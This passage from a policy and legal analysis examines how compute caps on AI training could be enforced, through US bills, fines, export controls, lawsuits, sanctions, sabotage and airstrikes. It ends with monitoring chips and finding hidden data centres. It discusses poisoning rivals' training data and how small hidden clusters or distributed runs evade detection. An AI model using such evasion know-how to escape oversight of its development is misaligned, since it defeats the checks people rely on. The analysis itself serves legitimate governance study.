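The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it and may go ahead without its lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues describe a new version that would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

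A cap on training compute could have majority support in Congress and still not become law. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If he vetoed a cap and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 in the Senate.

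### Can a developer afford the fines?

In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is right, the company takes in about $192 million a day. A fine of $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act would cost it about 5% of that, and one of $20 million under the Kill Switch Act about 10%. The largest European fine would be $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

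It is more important to compare the fine with what the developer would gain by carrying on. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about 290 days, so a developer that defied an order throughout would owe $2.9 billion. If the finished model raised annual revenue of $70 billion by a tenth for one year, it would bring in $7 billion, and the developer might still profit after other costs. A daily fine also favours developers with more chips, because they finish sooner. With 300,000 H100s, the same run would take about 97 days and cost only $970 million in fines.

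The fine could ruin a small developer. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers companies of any size that train models above 10²⁶ operations. A company with $50 million in yearly revenue would lose 73 days' revenue for each day it disobeyed. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in Europe, avoids some of this unfairness, but it could be tiny for a company that is funded by investors and has little revenue.

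The government could claim several violations on the same day, which would raise the total. But a rich developer would have more reason to fear the bill's other penalties. The Attorney General could get a court order against a continuing violation without proving irreparable harm, and a judge can keep increasing the penalties for contempt until a company obeys. Shareholders pay a company's fines, but anyone who wilfully broke the emergency order, including the executive who gave the instruction, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

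The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. It provides for 10-year bans from the industry, forfeiture of assets, and prison sentences of up to 20 years for some reckless breaches. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released before they introduced the bill, Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentences with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison makes sense for someone who knowingly builds a system able to disempower humanity, but it is far less convincing for someone who trains a fairly ordinary model of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

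### The export controls of June 2026

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw models without using any of these bills. In early June 2026, its stated policy was to keep reviews voluntary. An executive order let developers choose whether to submit new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and the administration had reportedly dropped the idea of mandatory reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Later that month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

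Export controls limit which foreigners may receive goods or technology, and do not directly restrict what a company may build at home. But a company that cannot reliably identify its foreign users may have to withdraw a product from everyone. American rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so these controls could slow training.

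Critics challenged the legal basis of the controls. One difficulty is that someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not the model. The Commerce Department has advised since 2009 that renting out computing capacity is not in itself an export. The government could reply that a model's answers may contain dangerous technology. That would justify controlling those answers, but not necessarily everything else the model does.

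The government withdrew the controls after nearly three weeks, far less time than a court usually needs to settle such a question. A company can therefore lose weeks of business under a power that nobody has properly tested. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 worsens this by exempting export decisions from most of the ordinary rules on hearings and court review. Even the FRONTIER Act's limited hearing would be better for the developer.

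Courts have stopped a president from taking this kind of shortcut before. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government argued that a stoppage would endanger the troops, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to seize the mills.

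The FRONTIER Act is meant to close off such shortcuts. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer mainly because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other attempt would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But an official could try to get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign spies. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was the main reason for the restriction.

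### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida is asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Unlike the export controls, such an order would apply to training. It would not cap compute, because OpenAI could train a model of any size with the right safeguards.

A lawsuit has some advantages over an executive order. Florida has to prove its claims in front of a judge who does not work for the attorney general, and OpenAI can question the evidence before a final judgment. But a court can only apply the law to the case it is hearing, so if Florida won, OpenAI would have to stop while its competitors carried on, even if their models were equally dangerous. Judges are also poorly equipped to supervise AI research for years, and would have to specify what counts as a safeguard and who is independent enough to check it.

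OpenAI is based in California, so an order against developing models would mostly govern work done outside Florida. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not use penalties to change a company's lawful conduct in other states. Florida can answer that a dangerous model would hurt people in Florida wherever OpenAI trained it. That is a good reason to let Florida sue over harm to its residents, but a weaker reason to let one state decide how the whole country develops AI.

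Congress could also limit cases of this kind. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new requirements for developers to have their catastrophic risks audited, but it would preserve generally applicable laws. The fate of Florida's request might then depend on whether a court saw it as a remedy under one of those laws or as a new audit requirement.

### Vague definitions

American courts may strike down a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids. The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill is open to this objection. Their early summary included systems that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered models already on sale. The bill as introduced defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This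 wording is narrower, but it does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert, or which tests would be used.

A limit of 10²⁵ operations is much easier to understand, and a court can check the records afterwards. When the penalty is prison, a crude rule may be fairer than one too subtle to follow. The bill would still need to say clearly whether a "teacher" model's compute counts towards the limit. The FRONTIER Act at least specifies that later fine-tuning counts towards its threshold.

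### Arbitrary orders

Developers have good reason to worry about who would hold the emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who works for the President, could use an order to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help its rival. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, but anyone designing an emergency power should allow for the possibility that its holder will have conflicts of interest.

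The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against this. Every order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress must receive a copy within three days. The Secretary has to publish final orders, must lift an order when the danger has passed, and may not repeat a provisional order on the same facts.

These safeguards leave a serious gap. The Secretary picks the officer who conducts the hearing, and a court can review a provisional order only after a final order has been issued. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court could consider whether the evidence had supported it, even though a delay that long may matter more to a company in a close race than any fine.

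Courts have long allowed governments to act first and hear the owner later. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy food that its inspectors thought was rotten. But the Court relied on the owner's right to sue afterwards, which the FRONTIER Act would partly take away. Congress could preserve that right by letting a court review every provisional order within two weeks while the order stayed in force. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to this. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Nothing in the bill would make an appeals court wait for a second order before reviewing the first.

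Renewable powers also tend to become permanent. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it 46 years later. The Secretary could likewise renew a final order every 90 days indefinitely. Requiring a vote in Congress after, say, the second renewal would make it harder for a temporary restriction to become a permanent cap on one company.

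### Free speech

A developer may argue that a cap violates its freedom of speech because code and models express ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court considered export controls on encryption software, which a law professor wanted to post online. It held that the First Amendment protects computer source code but did not strike down the controls. Courts have not settled whether training a model is speech.

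Even if training a model includes speech, the government may restrict it when it has an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more than it needs to. The Supreme Court used this test in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to uphold the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card as a protest. A compute cap fits the first part of the test well because it limits the number of operations, regardless of what the model will output. An order against a model because its answers help people make weapons would be harder to defend on this ground, since it depends on the content of those answers, although the government would have a very strong reason for it.

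The developer's best precedent may be a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The first $100,000 worth was exempt, so the tax fell on a handful of large newspapers, and the Court feared that governments could use such taxes to intimidate the press. A cap that affects only a few large developers looks similar. The government would answer that it is capping very large training runs because they are dangerous, which using large amounts of ink is not. The free-speech argument is useful partly because it would force the government to produce evidence of that danger.

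### Foreign rivals

A national cap may let developers in other countries take the lead. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters of the bill promise that it will protect against catastrophic risks without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive. That is plausible for an emergency order, which stops one dangerous model and leaves every other American developer free to compete. Such an order would also apply, at least formally, to foreign companies that did business in the United States.

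The objection is much stronger against a pause for every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP. American developers would have to stop work on their next models while Chinese developers could continue. The pause might still be worth having if American models were the main danger to Americans, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model trained abroad. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but their pause would begin even if no other country had agreed to one.

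## What may other states do when a government shelters the refusing developer?

Other states may criticise a government that shelters a refusing developer, stop selling it chips and impose most economic sanctions. They may not bomb the developer's data centre unless the UN Security Council authorises it or they face an armed attack, and a large training run is not an armed attack. The law on sabotage is unsettled. A state that never joined an agreement on caps does not break a treaty by allowing such a run. International law therefore allows weaker measures than some supporters of a cap think enforcement needs.

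Suppose a group of states has agreed to cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP. A state outside the group, the host state, lets a company begin a 10²⁶ FLOP run that will take about a month on 100,000 H100 chips. The member states could respond in several ways.

| Measure | When international law allows it | Against the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Protests, visa bans, expelling diplomats | At any time | Lawful |
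| Chip export controls | Unless a trade treaty forbids them | Usually lawful |
| Economic sanctions | Unless they breach a treaty or another state's immunity | Mostly lawful |
| Sabotage | If it is not force and does not coerce a state over its own affairs | Doubtful |
| Armed force | With consent, Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence | Unlawful without the Security Council |

### Pressure that breaks no rule

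In international law, a retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty. The members could expel the host state's diplomats, refuse visas to the developer's staff or end joint research, all without having to prove that the training run was dangerous.

States can also negotiate a substitute for treaty membership. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections of its nuclear sites through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for compute.

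Chip export controls are usually lawful too, because no general rule obliges a state to sell. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict export bans between members, but they make an exception for essential security interests in certain situations, including an emergency in international relations. The United States holds that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, and said it could check whether an emergency existed. A disagreement about AI safety between otherwise friendly countries might not qualify as an emergency.

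Export controls do not affect chips the developer already has, so the run in the example would finish in a month whether or not anyone sold the host state another chip. The host state may also retaliate. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, after the United States cut off its supply of advanced chips.

Sanctions can also restrict other trade and freeze assets. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the general rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did violate a treaty of friendship between the two countries. The members would therefore have to check their own treaties with the host state. Freezing the reserves of its central bank would be harder to defend than freezing the developer's accounts, because the property of foreign states has special protection.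 Freezing the developer's accounts is also fairer to the host state's people, most of whom have nothing to do with the training run.

Some campaigners would rely mainly on measures like these. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in 2026 that a coalition could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation to deter outsiders from developing superintelligence.

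### Countermeasures need a prior wrong

When one state wrongs another, the injured state may respond with an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty between them. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first ask the wrongdoer to stop. Its response must aim to restore compliance, be proportionate to the injury, be reversible where possible and not involve force.

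Suppose the members of the cap agreement want to close their airports to the host state's airlines, which have a treaty right to land there. If the host state had joined the agreement and then allowed a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the members could close their airports as a countermeasure. But the host state never joined, so it owes them no duty to keep training below that limit. If they closed their airports anyway, they would be the first to break the law, and the host state could take countermeasures against them.

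The members' best reply is that the host state has broken a different duty, which is to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm abroad. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. Courts have since developed the general duty, and the International Court of Justice applied it to climate change in a 2025 advisory opinion. The duty can include assessing the risk beforehand and consulting the countries that may be harmed. A government that let a company begin a very large training run without any such assessment might well be breaching it.

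This argument is promising, but it supports testing much better than it supports a cap. The host state could order a serious assessment, share the results with its neighbours and then let the run of 10²⁶ FLOP go ahead. The members would have to end their countermeasures at that point, unless they could show that the host state was still being careless. They would also have to meet the same standard with their own developers.

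### The plea of necessity

International law sometimes excuses a state for breaking a duty to another state that has done nothing wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state that helped create the peril cannot use this excuse.

In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. When attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. This is an imperfect precedent for the members to use against the data centre, because the tanker was an abandoned wreck at sea that was already polluting beaches, while the data centre is a working business on another state's territory, and nobody has seen it do any damage.

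A closer case concerns a dam on the Danube. Hungary had promised Czechoslovakia that it would build the dam, but stopped work in 1989 because it feared damage to Budapest's water supply. The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 1997. The court accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to happen, but found Hungary's fears too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to protect its water.

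The ruling helps the members with the delay between training a model and any catastrophe, but not with the uncertainty about whether one would happen. Experts' estimates of the danger differ too widely for anyone to call it certain. The United States and China would also face the problem that their own developers have done the most to create the danger. Necessity never excuses aggression against another state. At most it might excuse closing the airports, or perhaps briefly interrupting the training run.

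### Sabotage

States have often used sabotage in peacetime. In 1916, while the United States was neutral in the First World War, German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour that were meant for the Allies.

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully poison the data that China uses to train AI, secretly altering it so that the models learn the wrong things. They do not recommend this, but they think it would rarely amount to force and that no rule forbids sabotage as such. The main obstacle is the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that the intended outcome matters most, so an operation meant to dictate China's actions might be unlawful, but a carefully limited one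 might not be.

On that reasoning, sabotage meant to enforce a cap is more likely to be illegal than sabotage meant only to slow a rival down. Secretly spoiling one training run may not interfere with the host state's policy, but threatening to spoil every run until the state accepts the cap is plainly an attempt to dictate that policy. Yet enforcers need to make that threat openly to deter anyone.

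Governments also disagree about whether hacking can be illegal without coercion. France and the Netherlands hold that breaking into computers in another country can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said that no separate rule of this kind exists for cyber operations.

Poisoning data is also risky, whether or not it is lawful. A developer that does not notice may release a powerful model with hidden faults, which is one of the outcomes a cap is meant to prevent. Cutting the data centre's power for a week would be safer, as long as no hospital shared the supply.

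Sabotage that destroys machinery comes closer to armed force. Around 2010, malware called Stuxnet, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. The Lieber Institute article notes that many people consider this a use of force, although no state has formally called it one. Malware that burned out 100,000 chips would do about $3 billion of damage, and the host state could reasonably treat it much like a bombing.

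### Armed force under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, so a coalition may violate the Charter just by threatening to bomb any data centre that exceeds the coalition's cap on training compute.

The first exception is consent. Members of an agreement might accept in advance that others may use force on their territory. The founding treaty of the African Union, for instance, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. The host state in the example has not given such consent. The members cannot give themselves a right to attack outsiders by writing it into their agreement, because the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

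The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace even if nobody has broken the law or attacked anyone. It has interpreted "threat" broadly enough to include the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. It could therefore order the host state to stop the run and authorise force if that state refused. This would be the members' most secure legal basis, but it requires nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could each veto action against themselves, so the Council could act only against weaker states that none of the five would protect.

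That leaves self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs." Many lawyers think that this includes an attack that is about to happen, and they usually take their test from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the border and burned the boat. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

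A month-long training run leaves plenty of time for deliberation. The members could answer with a looser reading, under which a state may act at its last realistic chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. They could say that nobody will be able to stop the model once the developer has trained it. But even this reading requires that somebody has decided to attack, and a developer that loses control of its model has had an accident. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 sent radioactive fallout over much of Europe, but no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked it.

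The members would have a better case if the host state were building the model as a weapon. But acquiring a weapon is different from attacking someone with it. Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), acknowledge that the law generally forbids attacks on threats that are not imminent, but argue that it should allow some when an advanced AI system can calculate how events will unfold. Under their proposal, a state could act in 2021 against a threat that would not materialise until 2029, if the system had calculated that force would be a last resort by then and that acting sooner would do less harm. This would help the members only if they had reliable forecasts of what a model will do and trusted one AI system's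 prediction enough to bomb another. The lack of such forecasts is the main reason for wanting a cap.

The law has a good reason to be strict, though philosophers who care about the probability of harm rather than its timing may find it too strict. A court can check a police officer's prediction that a suspect was about to shoot, but usually no court can compel two hostile states to submit their predictions to it.

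### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

The closest precedent for bombing a data centre is Israel's attack on the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981. Iraq had bought the reactor from France but had not yet started it. Israel said Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and that bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material over the city. Supporters of a compute cap likewise want to act before a dangerous model exists.

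The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack twelve days later as a clear violation of the Charter. It noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Even the United States voted in favour, although its ambassador said her government objected because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The Council imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for breaking the law.

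Israel had arguments that the enforcers of a compute cap would lack. Iraq had fought it in several wars and did not recognise its right to exist, and everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do. If that did not justify a claim of self-defence, the possibility that a foreign company's next model will be dangerous probably does not either. However, a host state that had refused all inspections would have a weaker case than Iraq in that one respect.

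The attack may not have made Israel safer either. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that it pushed Iraq into a secret and much more determined weapons programme. A government whose data centre had been destroyed might similarly build several smaller ones underground.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. Most of the international lawyers who published opinions judged the strikes unlawful, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack with one. Defenders argued that Israel and Iran were already fighting, so each new strike needed no separate justification. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties the day before the bombing began. If force was probably unlawful even against a state that had broken its duties, it would be harder to justify against a state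 that had no such duties.

### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and colleagues nevertheless include armed force in the international agreement they proposed in November 2025. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would run inspections and could change the compute limits, subject to a veto by either country.

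If one party suspected another of cheating, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are very short for diplomacy, but a developer with 100,000 H100s could do about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 36 hours, five times the agreement's cap, and about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in five days. If the Council found a violation, it could demand that the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions."

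Article XII lets any party act against a state or company that is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to, and it expressly covers non-parties. The actions may include hacking, seizing groups of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort after trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But a party may skip those steps in an emergency or when time is short. The training run in the example lasts only a month, so enforcers could nearly always claim that time was short.

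The attacking state would have to publish its target, its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The Executive Council would review each action only afterwards. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also requires the Council to report to a conference of all the parties.

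These limits are sensible, but the review has a serious flaw. The United States and China have the most to gain from disabling a competitor, and each could probably block a finding against itself. If the United States bombed a data centre without good reason, for example, the Council would probably need American agreement to say so.

The agreement's definitions are also a problem, because they presume that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. The cap is so low that this would include anyone training a new model no larger than some already in public use. Proportionality should rule out a military strike over such a model, but the presumption would make it easier to argue for one. The annotations on If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describe the treaty's numbers as best guesses, and while best guesses may be an acceptable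 basis for inspections, they are a very poor basis for bombing.

Non-parties get less protection than parties. The 36-hour and five-day procedure applies only between parties, so a non-party has no right to explain itself before an attack. The parties also promise not to retaliate against each other's Protective Actions, but a non-party has made no such promise, and Article 51 would entitle it to defend itself if the attack was illegal.

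The agreement also relies on Article 51 and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because AI threats are so large and fast, but it cannot create that right by asserting it. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the strikes of June 2025, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that powerful states sometimes take such measures, but not that the measures are lawful. Iraq was also under binding Security Council orders to disarm, whereas the host state in the example is under no orders.

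Scher and colleagues explain that governments often leave such threats unspoken. They preferred to be explicit because a clear threat deters better and written conditions make abuse harder. That is a fair reason to write the conditions down, but they would prevent abuse much better if somebody other than the attacker had to approve the attack beforehand.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Much of this proposal goes back to Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that allied nuclear powers should accept some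 risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, and should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

Vice covered Yudkowsky's article under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed this. He meant that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that might kill everyone, even if it belonged to a nuclear power.

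His critics were wrong about the weapons he had in mind but right that he would accept a real danger of nuclear war. The headline also omits his main premise, that a sufficiently powerful AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Someone who believes this can reasonably prefer a nuclear war, which would leave survivors. In an online discussion of the article, one reader put the risk at around 1% and warned of "GPU imperialism", with a few powers deciding who may have advanced chips. Another replied that 1% of 8 billion people is still 80 million.

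A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* raised a different objection, that Yudkowsky would go beyond enforcing a treaty against its signatories and attack countries that had never signed. This is a good objection, because only states that sign have accepted the penalties.

In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that lawful force differs from private violence because it is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." Publishing the cap and its penalties would give the host state fair warning, and the state could avoid an attack by stopping the training run. But any clear ultimatum, even an unjust one, is predictable and avoidable. Domestic law also gives the people it binds a vote and a right to appeal, while a coalition that attacks an outside state gives that state neither.

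### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten each other's AI projects even if nobody agrees on a cap. A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead would fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the technology. It would therefore sabotage the rival's project, and because every state knows this, none would dare to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say the sabotage could escalate from spying and secret cyberattacks to missile strikes, and they suggest building data centres far from cities so that fewer people would die.

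Their argument is mainly about what states will do, not what they are entitled to do. A rival would respond to a bid for dominance rather than to a set number of FLOP, so it could allow a very large run that it thought harmless. Unlike the draft agreement, the arrangement gives no special role to a council of two countries. But a small state that cannot threaten anyone's data centres gains little from it.

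Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, questioned in 2025 whether such threats would be workable or stabilising, since a state that expects an attack can spread out its data centres or protect them better. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that states cannot reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence. They may overestimate its progress and attack for no reason, or underestimate it and attack too late. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a missile launch is hard to miss. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement, argued that the threat would need much clearer red lines.

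A cap could provide such a line, so the two approaches might work better together. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes one combination, in which an international organisation would hold the bulk of the most advanced computing power in a few secure sites. The deterrent would help persuade governments to join, but it would still do so by threatening to attack those that refuse.

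### Escalation, mistakes and pretexts

The gravest danger of using force to impose a cap is a wider war. Suppose that bombing the data centre would avert 16 million expected deaths, the figure for stopping one developer in the earlier worked example when the total risk was 1 in 100. If the attack also had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would cause 10 million expected deaths. Nearly all of those victims would be bystanders, so the attack would fall far short of saving five lives for each one lost. If the total risk were 1 in 1,000, the attack would cause more than six times as many expected deaths as it averted. These figures are invented, but they show that even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh a large risk from AI. The balance is much more favourable to an attack if the host state is weak and has no powerful ally.

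Enforcers may also attack the wrong place. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a factory in Sudan that the United States said was making an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence was weak, and the factory had supplied much of the country's medicine. Data centres are even easier to misjudge, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and the customer using them may be in another country.

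According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Even 10,000 H100s could reach the draft agreement's cap in about three days. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, five of which hide illegal training. If they flag 90% of illegal sites and 2% of legal ones, about 20 of the roughly 24 buildings they flag will be legal, which is accurate enough for choosing where to inspect but not for choosing what to bomb.

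A cap could also become a pretext for protecting a state's own industry, as some suspected when Canada seized the trawler *Estai*. A leading AI power that destroys data centres abroad weakens its own companies' competitors. A coalition would be more believable if its own developers had already stopped training above the cap, and if an attack needed the approval of states without leading developers.

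Supporters of enforcement reply that an unenforced ban protects nobody, because the most careful developers would stop and the least careful would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

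They also hope that a credible threat would make force unnecessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that no government that understood the danger would want to build superintelligence, any more than North Korea wants to start a nuclear war. It adds that a leader who disagreed would still hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia and other powers if they all made clear that they considered the project a threat to their lives. This is plausible if those powers are united, but then none of the Security Council's five permanent members would have reason to veto a resolution, and the powers could act lawfully. A coalition that cannot get such a resolution probably lacks the unity that the deterrent depends on.

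Enforcement does not always require force, which is another problem with the reply. Members that control the supply of advanced chips can keep an outsider from building a large cluster, and this breaks few rules and kills nobody. Withholding chips works best years before a dangerous training run. Once the host state has 100,000 chips and a month to go, the members have only bad options, and the legal ones may be too slow.

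## Would a cap achieve enough to justify forcing it?

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP might keep developers from surpassing today's largest models for one to four years, after which better algorithms would let them do so within the cap. Force has to be proportionate, so a cap is much harder to justify if developers can evade it or if training compute soon stops being a good measure of danger.

### What enforcers can check today

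The methods for monitoring compute that work today are mostly old. Inspectors can visit data centres, cloud companies can hand over billing records, customs data can show where chips went, and electricity meters can reveal a large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to govern chips and rates these as ready to use. They show more about where chips are than what they are doing. A building that draws 10 megawatts may be training a model or simulating the weather, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that sorts computing jobs by type has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

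Chip registries and location checks need more engineering but no new science. A trusted server checks a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

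The most direct tools for policing a cap are still being researched. They include tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches inside the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding bugs, not to stop an owner from falsifying them. Ansari cites one estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

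Ansari argues that tampering doesn't have to be impossible as long as it leaves traces for inspectors to find, which is roughly how nuclear inspections work.

### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors can only visit places they know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites tend to miss data centres with fewer than 10,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 needs only the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

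The table shows how long each site would take to reach three of the proposed caps, at the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip.

| H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like any small commercial site | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
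| 10,000 | Usually visible unless someone hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A strict cap is much harder to police than a loose one, because a secret project would need only about 80 H100s to pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, compared with about 80,000 to pass 10²⁷. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across distant sites, so inspectors will learn less from the size of any single site.

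Sales records help to account for advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. New chips are easier to follow because so few factories can make them. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only once for chips that are already hidden.

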